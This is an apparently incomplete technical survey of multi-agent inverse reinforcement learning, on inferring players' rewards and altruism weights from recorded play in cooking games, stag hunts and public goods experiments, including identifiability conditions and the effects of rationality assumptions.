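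Suppose the potential is 3 while the partner holds an onion and 0 otherwise, and ignore discounting. If the partner always collects the onion at once, the chef gains 3 extra points by passing it and loses them a step later, when the partner drops it in the pot. A researcher who has only seen this partner may attach the 3 points to the action "pass an onion". With a new partner who never collects the onion, an agent trained on that reward would gain the points without losing them later, so it would keep passing onions for points unrelated to what the chef wanted. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues more generally that a shaped reward can produce the right behaviour under one set of rules and the wrong behaviour under another.

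### What a second player adds

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the observed play is an equilibrium. In the onion example, the set is the line e = 2.5 − 5λ.

Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare, to illustrate how large the set can be. The table compares one version of the game with two alternatives from their work.

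| Choices | True payoffs | Alternative A | Alternative B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 each | 2 each | 2 each |
| One hunts stag, the other hare | 0 each | 0 each | −1 for the stag hunter, 2 for the hare hunter |
| Both hunt hare | 1 each | −1 each | −10 each |

If both hunters choose stag every time, a researcher who assumes a Nash equilibrium learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. All three columns meet that condition. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium in the true game, but not under alternative A, where a hunter does better by choosing stag if the other chooses hare. Under alternative B, one hunting stag and the other hare is an equilibrium. An agent trained on B might hunt hare while its partner waits for help with the stag, and in the true game both would then get nothing.

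Freihaut and Ramponi prove that whichever non-constant reward an algorithm picks from the feasible set of a single Nash equilibrium, there is some game in which agents trained on that reward can settle on very poor play. One agent could then gain on the order of 1/(1 − γ) by changing only its own policy. With γ = 0.99, that is on the order of 100 times the reward of a single step. This is a worst case and may not apply to a typical kitchen game. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that rewards inferred from an equilibrium may fail to capture the whole game, though it identifies special cases, including auctions, where the rewards are unique.

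Assuming that players follow a quantal response equilibrium removes part of the problem, because they then take every action with some probability, so the recordings also cover responses to unusual moves. In simple simulated games, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred under this assumption created no new equilibria of the kind in alternative B and correlated better with the true rewards.

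However, players choose before they see what their partner does at that step, so their choices reveal only a reward averaged over the partner's possible actions. If two chefs have six actions each, each chef's reward function has 36 entries per state, one for every pair of actions, but the chef's play provides only six probabilities per state. Passing an onion may be worth a lot when the partner is ready and little when the partner is busy, or the same in both cases, and the average would not show which. Rare actions make estimation harder. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the error in a reward divides by the partner's true probability of the action and again by its estimated probability. If the partner takes an action 1% of the time, the bound allows errors in other estimates to grow 10,000-fold.

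When the data don't single out one reward, some researchers estimate the whole set of rewards that could explain the play. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) constructs a set of feasible reward parameters, and *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* works out how quickly such a set can be learned from data. Zhang and colleagues instead look for one representative reward that is compatible with the play, without claiming that it is the true one.

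Another response is to restrict the form of the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards can be identified up to a constant if each player's reward is the sum of a part that depends on their own action and a part that depends on their partner's, and if the recordings cover enough variation in partners or rules. The altruism-weighted reward has this form.

### One player in several groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis use that reward to ask when recordings can separate a player's altruism weight from their intrinsic rewards. For two players it is Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢrₖ, where each intrinsic reward depends only on the state and that player's own action. Under a quantal response equilibrium with precision κ, player i's action probabilities satisfy

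(1/κ) log πᵢ(a | s) = rᵢ(s, a) + λᵢr̄ₖ(s) + γE[Vᵢ(s′) | s, a] − Vᵢ(s).

Here Vᵢ(s) is the value of state s to player i, and r̄ₖ(s) is the partner's average intrinsic reward there. The partner's reward at this step doesn't depend on i's current action, so λᵢr̄ₖ(s) is the same whatever i does. Concern for the partner therefore affects i's choice only through the value of the next state. For example, a caring chef passes an onion because doing so leads to states where the partner can make soup.

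Villin and Dimitrakakis first suppose that the researcher already knows every λ. Even then, the intrinsic rewards are identifiable only up to shaping of the form

δrᵢ(s, a) = γ Σ pₐ(s′ | s) φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ is any potential and pₐ(s′ | s) is the probability of the next state when player i takes action a and the partner plays as recorded. The 3 misplaced points for passing an onion are an example. They fit only because pₐ includes a partner who always collects.

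Research on single players had already found that observing behaviour driven by the same reward under different rules can remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gave conditions under which this works, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduced them to a simple test for two experts. In a multiplayer game, a new partner can serve the same purpose as new rules, because the same action in the same kitchen then has different consequences. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) builds on a related idea, in which a learning agent infers its partner's reward by interacting with them.

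Freihaut and Ramponi also prove a result for two partners, but it requires the player's average reward to be the same with both. Villin and Dimitrakakis instead assume that the player's intrinsic reward and altruism weight stay the same, and allow the player's total reward to change with the partner's interests.

### The rank condition

A false change to a player's intrinsic rewards goes unnoticed if it looks like shaping in both groups. It may use a potential φ in one group and φ′ in the other, but it must be the same change:

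(I − γTₐ)φ = (I − γT′ₐ)φ′ for every action a.

Tₐ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to every other when the player takes action a and the rest of the first group play as recorded. T′ₐ is the same table for the second group, and I is the identity matrix. One solution always exists, in which φ and φ′ equal the same constant everywhere, and it only adds a constant to the reward. The two groups are different enough if there is no other solution. In matrix form, with one row of blocks for each of the m actions, the condition is

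rank of

| First group | Second group |
|---|---|
| I − γTₐ₁ | I − γT′ₐ₁ |
| … | … |
| I − γTₐₘ | I − γT′ₐₘ |

= 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each unknown potential, and its rank is the number of independent constraints on them. A rank one short of the number of unknowns leaves only the constant free.

A small example with γ = 0.9 has two states (the partner has an onion or doesn't) and two actions (pass and keep). An onion stays with the partner for one step unless the chef passes another. If one partner collects every passed onion and another collects none, the matrix has rank 3, as the condition requires. If both collect every passed onion, the rank is only 2.

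The condition also holds when the second partner collects 99% of the onions. But recordings with two such similar partners would hardly differ, so a researcher would need a huge number of recordings to make use of the difference. Meeting the condition shows that unlimited data would be enough, but not how much is needed.

Some of a player's preferences can never be inferred from recordings of play. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a negative result for games with variables that change regardless of what the player does, such as a clock. No partner can alter the clock, so no recording could show whether a chef in a cooking game enjoys the last ten seconds more than the first ten. An agent doesn't need this information, because such a preference never affects what the chef does.

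For a selfish player, two groups that meet the condition determine the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. If λ isn't zero, the player's reward can still shift by an amount that depends on the state, because a change in the partners' rewards can offset the shift. The researcher therefore needs to observe each partner in two groups too, which requires only one more player than the game has places. For example, if three chefs work in pairs, each chef appears in two of the pairs AB, BC and AC.

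Villin and Dimitrakakis's main theorem covers the case where the altruism weights are unknown. If every player appears in two groups that meet the rank condition, and the researcher knows the equilibrium policies and the precision exactly, then only one value of each weight λ fits those policies, and the intrinsic rewards are determined up to a constant. This requires no more groups than when the weights are known.

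### Why a wrong weight doesn't fit

Suppose chef A's true weight on the partner's rewards is 0.5 and a researcher tries 1 instead. Those rewards now count twice as much in A's total, so the researcher has to change something else to keep A's predicted play the same. The proof rules out three such changes.

One option is to adjust A's values, V. The rank condition allows V to change only by a constant, but the extra term, 0.5 times the partner's average reward, varies from state to state.

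Another is to subtract the extra term from A's own intrinsic reward. The researcher would have to subtract half of B's average reward when A works with B, and half of C's when A works with C. A has only one intrinsic reward function, so this works only if the two amounts match. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that the amounts can't match if B and C behave differently enough to meet the rank condition.

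The researcher could also halve the rewards of B and C. Since 1 times half a reward equals 0.5 times the whole, A's predicted play stays the same. But B and C also made choices, and with halved rewards the model predicts less consistent choices than the ones they made.

This last step depends on the precision. If B and C are selfish and the researcher doesn't know how consistent each player is, halving B's and C's rewards, doubling their precision and raising A's weight from 0.5 to 1 would leave every recording just as probable, so the researcher couldn't tell which weight is right. Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid this by assuming that all players have the same precision. If that shared precision is unknown, all the rewards can be scaled up or down together without changing the altruism weights. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows for competitive games that rewards and precision can be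 inferred together if the overall size of the rewards is fixed beforehand, a similar rank condition holds, and the players don't choose all actions equally often.

The argument also depends on partners' average reward varying between states. If a partner were equally happy whatever happened, no one could show concern for them by acting differently.

### Two ways to estimate the weights

With real recordings, researchers could rarely check the rank condition, because they know neither the exact policies nor the precision. They may also be unable to choose who plays with whom. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore apply their two Bayesian methods to whatever groups are available. A player has the same intrinsic rewards and λ in every group, so the recordings from one group limit the possible explanations for those from another.

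The *direct* method works as follows:

1. Guess an intrinsic reward for each player in every state and for every action, along with each player's λ.
2. For each group, draw a precision from the prior and compute the quantal response equilibrium under the guess.
3. Find the direction in which to change the guess so that the recorded actions become more probable, adding up the directions from all groups.
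4. Take a small step that combines this direction with the pull of the prior and some random noise.
5. Repeat many times, discard the early guesses and keep the rest.

Because of the noise, the guesses that remain cover a range of plausible rewards instead of settling on a single best one.

The *policy-first* method avoids computing equilibria:

1. For each group, use the same kind of noisy steps to draw many policies that could have produced the recordings. In situations with little data, the prior pulls these policies towards choosing all actions equally often.
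2. Guess the intrinsic rewards and altruism weights.
3. For each group, pick one of the sampled policies and a precision, and measure the gap between that policy and good play under the guess.
4. Take a small noisy step that reduces the gaps, again with the pull of the prior.
5. Repeat, discard the early guesses and keep the rest.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two measures of the gap. The *best-response gap* is the most that any player could gain by switching to a better policy, so computing it requires finding that policy. The *stability gap* is quicker to compute. They calculate the value of each action under the players' current policies, convert these values into probabilities with the quantal response formula, and use Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far these probabilities are from each player's current policy. They add up each player's divergences over all states, and the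 largest total is the gap.

For example, suppose a sampled policy passes an onion 16% of the time in a certain state. The divergence is 0.25 for a candidate reward that predicts 50% and 0.005 for one that predicts 20%. If candidates are weighted by exp(−c × gap), with c = 20 and no other differences, the second is about 140 times as probable as the first.

The policy-first method also approximates by treating a normalising constant as the same for every sampled policy, although the constant should differ between them. In tests on random games, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that it typically varied by less than 20%.

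### Random games

Villin and Dimitrakakis first tested the methods on computer-generated games with 512 states, five actions and three players. Four simulated players could form four groups of three. Their altruism weights were between −5 and 5, and each player had an intrinsic reward of 1 for some randomly chosen state-action pairs and 0 for the rest. Every method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or split evenly among the four groups.

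The table gives the squared error in the altruism weights, scaled so that random guessing scores 1, and the computing time for the version with the most groups.

| Method | Error in λ, four groups | Error in λ, one group | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 | 384 |
| Policy-first, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 | 684 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 | 6,200 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | 312 |
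| Yu and colleagues' adversarial method | – | 3.313 | 2,917 |

The rival methods cannot combine groups, so their errors are best compared with those of the other methods in the one-group column. Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted the rival methods to the altruism-weighted reward and gave them the true precision, but the adversarial method still did worse than random guessing.

Observing players in four groups cut the error of the policy-first method with the stability gap by a factor of about 15, to 0.024. This is still not very precise. If random guessing means drawing a weight evenly from −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6, more than half the distance between a selfish player and one who values the partner's reward as much as their own.

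The direct method did well with one group, even though the theory shows that one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. Its prior probably helped it choose among rewards that fit equally well, and the simulated players followed exactly the equilibrium model it assumes. It was less reliable in a second set of games, which had 16 states and four players drawn from a pool of six. Its errors there grew with the number of recordings, which Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute to the difficulty of fitting equilibria to more data.

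For the policy-first method, using five of the 15 possible groups in those games already removed much of the ambiguity. Adding more groups provided new information but left fewer recordings for each group.

In further three-player games, both methods struggled when the prior on intrinsic rewards was very narrow or very wide. With an almost flat prior, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than random guesses. The theorem needs no prior because it assumes perfect knowledge of the policies, but with a few hundred recordings the result depended on a reasonable prior. Inference also became harder when the simulated players played almost randomly or almost perfectly.

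### Three mildly hostile chefs

The other test used a small tomato-soup kitchen with three simulated chefs, two of whom work each shift. Chef 1 gets a reward for delivering soup, chef 3 for cooking it, and chef 2 for both. All three have altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, so they are indifferent or slightly hostile to their partners. They can pass each other ingredients or block the pot.

Villin and Dimitrakakis wanted to know whether recordings of such chefs could be used to build a helpful agent. They gave each method 1,000 recordings, either all from chefs 1 and 2 or divided among the three pairs. An AI agent then took the place of chef 1 or chef 2 in that pair. When it replaced chef 1, its reward was

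R = r̂₁ + λ_AI r̂₂,

where r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the inferred intrinsic rewards and the researchers choose λ_AI. They varied it from −8 to 8, while the remaining chef selfishly pursued their own true reward. For comparison, they trained an ideal agent on the true rewards of both chefs.

The last column below shows the difference between the remaining chef's return with the AI agent and with the ideal agent, averaged over all values of λ_AI.

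| Method | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the partner's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-first, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Policy-first, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 0.548 |

With recordings from all three pairs, the policy-first agent affected its partner almost exactly as the ideal agent did at settings from strongly hostile to strongly altruistic, even though no chef in the recordings was kind. The clone was bound to do badly at most settings because it repeats the recorded behaviour and has no λ_AI to change.

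The agents built with MAMQL failed in a more worrying way. As the researchers raised λ_AI to make the agents kinder, the partner's return didn't improve, and in some cases it fell, because the agents were serving the wrong goals. Suppose a slightly hostile chef often stands in front of the pot to get in the other's way. A method that mistakes this for something the chef enjoys may produce a "kind" agent that keeps that space clear for the chef, when the chef would rather have a tomato. Raising λ_AI makes the agent pursue that mistaken goal harder.

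The researchers replace the altruism weights inferred from the recordings with λ_AI in these agents, so the agents' success depends mainly on the intrinsic rewards. That success is weaker evidence that the method can measure small differences in altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis kept −5 to 5 as the range of possible weights. If the errors are scaled to guesses from that range, an error of 0.008 corresponds to being off by roughly 0.3 in the weight, more than the whole spread of the chefs' true weights.

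### From simulated chefs to people

All the demonstrators in these tests were simulated. They played quantal response equilibria, as the theory assumes, and both gap measures use these equilibria as the standard of good play. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that it is unclear whether their gap measures capture how people are irrational.

Both methods also need known transition rules, and they work state by state, so memory limits the size of the game. The test kitchen was the largest that fit on the graphics processor, and the researchers left out the direction each chef faces to save memory. Four directions for each of two chefs would multiply its 3,420 states by 16, to about 55,000.

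The analysis also assumes that swapping the players leaves the rules of the game unchanged, so the chefs start on the same square. The two-kitchen soup game breaks this assumption because one chef has a much longer walk to the onions.

Comparing groups also assumes that each player's weight λ stays the same regardless of partner or past events. If chef A likes B and dislikes C, changing partners changes A's weight as well as the consequences of A's actions. Three pairs then involve six weights instead of three, and the theorem no longer applies. If A passes onions to B but not to C, A may just prefer B, but the model would attribute the difference to what B and C want.

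Finally, the players must know each other's intrinsic rewards. A caring chef who hasn't been told that the new partner makes only tomato soup will keep leaving onions on the bridge, just like a chef who enjoys passing them. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this assumption reasonable for people who know each other well, but it is doubtful for strangers in a three-minute online game. Researchers could come closer to meeting it by showing players what earns each partner points.

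In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) model team members who don't know each other's goals at the start. The team members watch one another work and adapt to the goals they perceive.

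## Players who make mistakes, learn as they play or change their aims

Most of the fitting methods assume that players favour better actions without always choosing the best. For one player, the usual form of this assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*:

P(a | s) = exp(κ Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(κ Q*(s, a′))

Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. Many papers call the precision κ the rationality parameter and write it as β. If one action is worth 2 points more than another, the player is about 7 times as likely to choose it at κ = 1 and 2.7 times as likely at κ = 0.5. The model is still standard. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method that can infer rewards from the raw pixels of a video game.

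### What a wrong precision does

Recordings reveal only the product of κ and the reward, so a researcher who assumes twice the true κ infers rewards half their true size. This does no harm if the whole reward shrinks together, because the best policy stays the same. It does distort the altruism weight λ when the researcher has already fixed part of the reward, such as the points for a player's own soup. In the invented kitchen, where passing an onion loses the helper 2.5 points and gains the partner 5, the inferred weights are:

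| Assumed κ | λ for players who pass 16% of the time | λ for players who pass 84% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Too low a κ exaggerates the difference between the two groups, and too high a κ pulls both towards the break-even weight of 0.5.

Using one κ for everyone can also make groups with the same λ appear to differ. Suppose two groups both have λ = 0.2, but one is practised at video games and has κ = 1, while the other is new to them and has κ = 0.5. The practised players pass 18% of the time and the beginners 32%, because mistakes push every choice towards even odds and so make rare sharing more common. A researcher who assumes κ = 1 for both groups would estimate the beginners' λ at 0.35 and wrongly conclude that they are more generous.

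*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating κ requires a calibration reward, meaning a task in which the researcher already knows what the person wants. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this kind of calibration by giving simulated people four known reward functions and observing five responses to each. Using the κ estimated from those responses, they inferred unknown rewards almost as well as with the true κ. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the estimated κ also gave much better results than a default of 1. They also report a benefit in a study with real people.

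Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating κ does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a chef would gain 1.5 points of total reward by passing an onion but keeps it by mistake. Under the true reward, the probability of that slip is 18% at κ = 1 and 0.2% at κ = 4, so at κ = 4 a single slip is strong evidence against the correct reward.

In a kitchen game, players could first cook alone for a known payment per soup. But a player may be more consistent when cooking than when deciding whether to help, and Ghosal and colleagues argue for using a separate κ for each kind of response. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets κ vary from one observation to the next, but it applies this to people's comparisons of AI outputs, not to game play.

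### A call for help that the player misses

Suppose a chef has λ = 0.8 and κ = 1, so they pass an onion 82% of the time when they know their partner wants one. But they are watching the stove and notice only one in five of the partner's calls. They therefore pass after about 16% of calls, and the standard model estimates their λ as 0.17.

No value of κ can correct this. With λ = 0.8, passing is the better action, so the model predicts that the chef passes at least half the time, however error-prone they are. It can reach 16% only by lowering λ. Boltzmann mistakes make play more random, whereas a missed call always leaves the partner with nothing.

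A researcher could detect the problem by letting the chef help without losing anything. The inattentive chef would still pass after only about 20% of calls, while an attentive chef with λ = 0.17 would pass after 70%. A researcher could also model what the player knows. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats apparently irrational acts as sensible choices by someone with an imperfect memory, and infers the memory's limits from behaviour. It assumes that both the player and the researcher know the rules by which the situation changes.

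False beliefs about a partner cause similar problems. A chef who wrongly thinks the partner never checks the bridge is planning for a different game from the one the researcher modelled. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the Boltzmann model is robust to many errors in how it describes people's choices, but that none of the standard models is robust to wrong transition rules or a wrong discount factor.

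A mistaken belief can also make a preference easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who should avoid a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to head for the preferred reward, which reveals the preference. A chef who overestimates the chance that a partner will collect an onion may also reveal a concern that a realistic chef would have no reason to act on. The researcher must know about the optimism to infer these preferences correctly.

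### Mistakes with a pattern

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's mistakes from data. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Treating the missed deadline as random error doesn't reveal whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later.

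Researchers have to assume something about how a player plans, because any behaviour fits any reward if the method of planning can be anything. For example, a player who maximises a reward acts exactly like one who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans nearly perfectly or that the researcher knows the reward in some of the tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

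They tested this on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small grid worlds, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, with 8,000 demonstrations of each. An agent trained on the inferred reward earned 89.5% of the maximum on average when some rewards were known and 86.4% when none were. With the same network, it earned 79.7% when they assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when they assumed perfect play. With neither known rewards nor the assumption of nearly perfect planning, it earned 2.6%.

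The network was an imperfect planner. For a perfect demonstrator, an exact planning calculation led to 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the network. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their results are more mixed than this suggests, since the exact calculation led to only 8.7% when the demonstrator chose noisily. Recordings of people would also rarely include thousands of examples per player.

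Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, addressed mistakes that a person repeats. If someone takes a longer route to work four days running, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on day five, because it treats each day's error as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(π) ∝ exp(κ J(π)),

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. A person is likely to have a good policy, but whichever one they have, they keep. Observing a few actions then helps to predict later ones.

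They tested both models on recordings of pairs of people making soup for a shared score in three game kitchens. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a behavioural clone trained on many recordings from the same kitchens, although the new model used data only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

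This experiment assumed a known reward rather than inferring one. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if a model can't explain play when the reward is known, it can't be trusted to recover an unknown reward from play. For altruism, the danger is that the model will treat one habit as many separate decisions. The Boltzmann model gives a caring chef with λ = 0.8 and κ = 1 a chance of about 4 in 100 million of keeping ten onions in a row. If one in five such chefs has never noticed the bridge, the real chance is about one in five.

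### Different groups behind one average

In one group, one player in five always shares and the rest never do. In another, each player shares a fifth of the time. The pooled recordings show a 20% sharing rate in both groups, and fitting them with κ = 1 gives the same λ of 0.22.

An agent in the worse kitchen should treat the two groups differently. Suppose a trip to the bridge gains it 5 points if an onion is there and loses 2 if not. With a 20% chance of an onion, a trip loses 0.6 points on average, so an agent that relies on the average never goes. That is right for the second group, but with the first the agent should check once and keep going only if it finds an onion. Over ten chances to collect, this earns 50 points with one player in five and loses 2 with each of the others, an average gain of 8.4.

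Grouping choices by player helps show whether everyone shares at the same rate or the sample mixes players who share at different rates. If everyone shared a fifth of the time, a player would share ten onions out of ten about once in 10 million cases. Giving varied widely in the soup-game sample, so it is worth checking for such a mixture there too.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier methods that sort demonstrations into groups, fit a reward to each group, and repeat both steps until the results stop changing. These methods assume that a player has the same aim throughout an episode, so they would miss the changes of aim in a player who shares for several rounds, stops, and then starts again.

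### Hierarchical inverse Q-learning

Zhu and colleagues' own method, *hierarchical inverse Q-learning*, allows such changes. It assumes that a player has a small number of reward functions, which the researchers call intentions, and follows one at a time. After each step the player either keeps the current intention or switches, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. Fitting starts from a guess and repeats three steps:

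1. Use the whole recording to compute how probable each intention was at each moment.
2. Update the starting and switching probabilities to match.
3. Fit a reward function to each intention, drawing more heavily on the moments when it was probably active.

The third step computes differences in value from the logarithms of the action probabilities, then obtains the reward by subtraction, as MAMQL does.

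Whether a lapse is more likely to be a slip or a change of intention depends on how often players switch intentions. Suppose a player contributes with probability 0.9 when their intention is cooperative and 0.1 when it is selfish. Their intention is known to be cooperative in one round, and they contribute nothing in the next. If players switch intentions between rounds 5% of the time, there is a 32% chance that this player has switched, so the lapse is probably a slip. That chance rises to 90% if players switch half the time.

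Zhu and colleagues tested the method on mice. For thirsty mice in a maze, it found one intention that led to the water and another that led back to the entrance. In a task where mice chose between two water spouts, it found three intentions, which the researchers named exploitation (86% correct choices), disengagement (64%) and exploration (56%). An "intention" in this method can therefore reflect a period of inattention or experimenting as well as a change in what the animal wants.

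### Public goods games with 2,938 people

Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in earlier experiments. In a *public goods game*, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to contribute to a shared project. Player i earns

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + μ × (sum of all contributions),

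where e is the number of tokens received, cᵢ is the player's contribution and μ is between 0 and 1. With four players, 10 tokens each and μ = 0.4, contributing one token loses the giver 0.6 and earns the other three 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 16 instead of 10. Players saw the others' average contribution after each round.

The researchers first sorted players by the pattern of their play, using *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses two sequences to line up their rises and falls. Suppose one player contributes 10, 10, 10, 0 and another contributes 10, 0, 0, 0. Adding the squared differences round by round gives a distance of 200, but after warping the distance is zero, because both players contribute fully and then stop. The researchers compared both each player's own contributions and the average of the others' contributions.

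In the ten-round games, this produced six clusters:

- free riders, who contributed little throughout;
- "Switchers", who often moved between high and low contributions;
- players who contributed nearly everything and then abruptly stopped, in any round;
- players whose contributions fell gradually, with most giving up towards the end;
- players who contributed a lot even when others did not;
- players who contributed a lot in groups where others did too.

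Hausladen and colleagues then fitted two intentions to each cluster. They divided contributions into five levels and used the other players' average contribution as the state. They labelled one intention cooperative and the other defecting after comparing the results with the players' contributions. Free riders and steady cooperators mostly kept one intention, while the Switchers changed intention 39–48% of the time.

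The researchers classified everyone in a cluster as Switchers if the cluster's inferred intentions changed often, crossed the halfway point often and barely depended on the previous round. Clusters meeting all three conditions contained 628 people, or 21.4% of the sample. Earlier studies had left between 18.5% and 32% of players in categories such as "confused" or "other", and the researchers argue that their model explains this remainder.

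| Rounds | Switchers | Share | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 456 | 41% | 10, 40 or 100 |
| 10 | 123 | 34% | 4 |
| 20 | 49 | 10% | 3 to 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

The figures for the ten-round games and the whole sample leave out 200 people who, according to the supplement, played ten rounds in groups of 40.

Hausladen and colleagues suggest that the share falls because players are unsure at first and settle on a strategy as they gain experience. But the games differed in more than length, since the seven-round games had unusually large groups and the 20-round data included games in which players could punish each other. A fairer test would count the Switchers using only the first seven rounds of the 30-round games.

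### Intention, confusion or exploration

The Switchers are not a clearly separate type. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better players fit their own cluster than the nearest other one. In the ten-round games, Switchers averaged 0.00, compared with 0.47 for free riders and 0.48 for consistent cooperators. Across all six clusters, 26.9% of players were closer to another cluster than to their own, and the clusters explained 29.5% of the variation in play.

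The evidence for two intentions is also mixed. Adding a second intention improved predictions of play held back from fitting, but it raised the Bayesian information criterion by 75.2. This score penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. Hausladen and colleagues chose two intentions because adding the second brought the largest gain in prediction and the smallest rise in the criterion. Judged by the criterion alone, one intention is best, but prediction kept improving up to five, the most they tried.

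They interpret a switching rate near 50% as a distinct way of making decisions, "neither noise nor gradual learning". But at exactly 50%, the current intention gives no information about the next, so the model makes the same predictions as a single policy that mixes the two intentions' action probabilities equally. No recording could then distinguish a player who picks an aim at random each round from one with a single erratic policy. At 45% in both directions, the correlation between one round's intention and the next is only 0.1. The supplement itself describes the Switchers' behaviour as highly random.

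Other findings fit confusion or exploration at least as well. Switchers responded weakly to what others contributed, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.41 for other players. Someone who was testing what contributions do, or was unsure how the payoffs work, might play this way. The model's state also leaves out the number of rounds left and the player's own last contribution, so a player who consistently followed a rule based on either could seem to change intentions.

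Hausladen and colleagues note that economists have long disagreed about whether people contribute out of concern for others or because they misunderstand the game, though it is widely accepted that both play a part. Researchers could investigate the Switchers by having them play with programs, after telling them that nobody else earns anything. Players who switch because their concern for others comes and goes would then have little reason to contribute, while confused players would probably keep switching.

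The researchers advise patience with a partner who stops cooperating, since Switchers often start again. This is sensible on either interpretation, because a single low contribution from an erratic player reveals little. The interpretation matters more to a designer who wants to reuse the inferred rewards. An agent that copies the switching would stop cooperating about every other round, which is a poor result if the original players were only working out the rules.

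### Players who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who improves during the recording, when the observer sees the learner's actions but not their rewards. The answer depends on how the learner improves.

A *no-regret* learner's average loss per step, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify good actions for such a learner by predicting that the best action is whatever the learner last did in the same state. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, an observer who follows these predictions loses at most 1 point more in total than the learner.

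The observer can't recover how much better one action is than another, even from an endless recording. Suppose two chefs always cook their onions. One values cooking at 1 and sharing at 0, while the other values both equally and has settled on cooking. Neither has any regret and they act identically, but in a new kitchen where sharing is slightly easier, the indifferent chef would be happy to share and the other might not.

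Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a better result for a learner who makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the true values. Such a learner keeps trying worse actions at rates that reflect their value. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and converts the proportions into rewards:

R(a) = (1/κ) × (log p(a) − average of log p over all actions) + constant

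If the learner's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, the observer's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over that square root, so halving it takes about four times as many choices. The guarantee requires the correct κ, applies only once the learner has tried every action, and weakens when some actions are rare. It is not known whether an observer can also guarantee a close match to this learner's action probabilities, though the researchers offer conjectures.

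Early mistakes can still dominate a short recording. Suppose a chef shares 10% of the time in their first 50 choices, while learning what the bridge is for, and 50% of the time in the next 50. The overall sharing rate of 30% gives λ = 0.33 at κ = 1, while the later choices alone give λ = 0.5. Players in the soup-game sample carried only about ten onions each in the round used for fitting.

The analysis also assumes that the true reward and the environment's rules stay fixed while one person learns. When two people learn together, the value of passing an onion changes as the partner discovers the bridge. Players could learn the controls under fixed rules by practising with a scripted partner before recording, but a partner that helps them may also change how generous they are.

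## Turning an inferred reward into an agent that helps

Suppose an AI agent runs the kitchen next to the onion store and a person runs one that is a long walk from it. The designer has a reward function inferred from earlier players and must decide how the agent should use it. As before, the giver loses 2.5 points by passing an onion, and a partner who wants the onion gains 5. But some partners make tomato soup and don't want onions, and the agent can't tell in advance which kind of partner it has.

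### Adopting the players' reward

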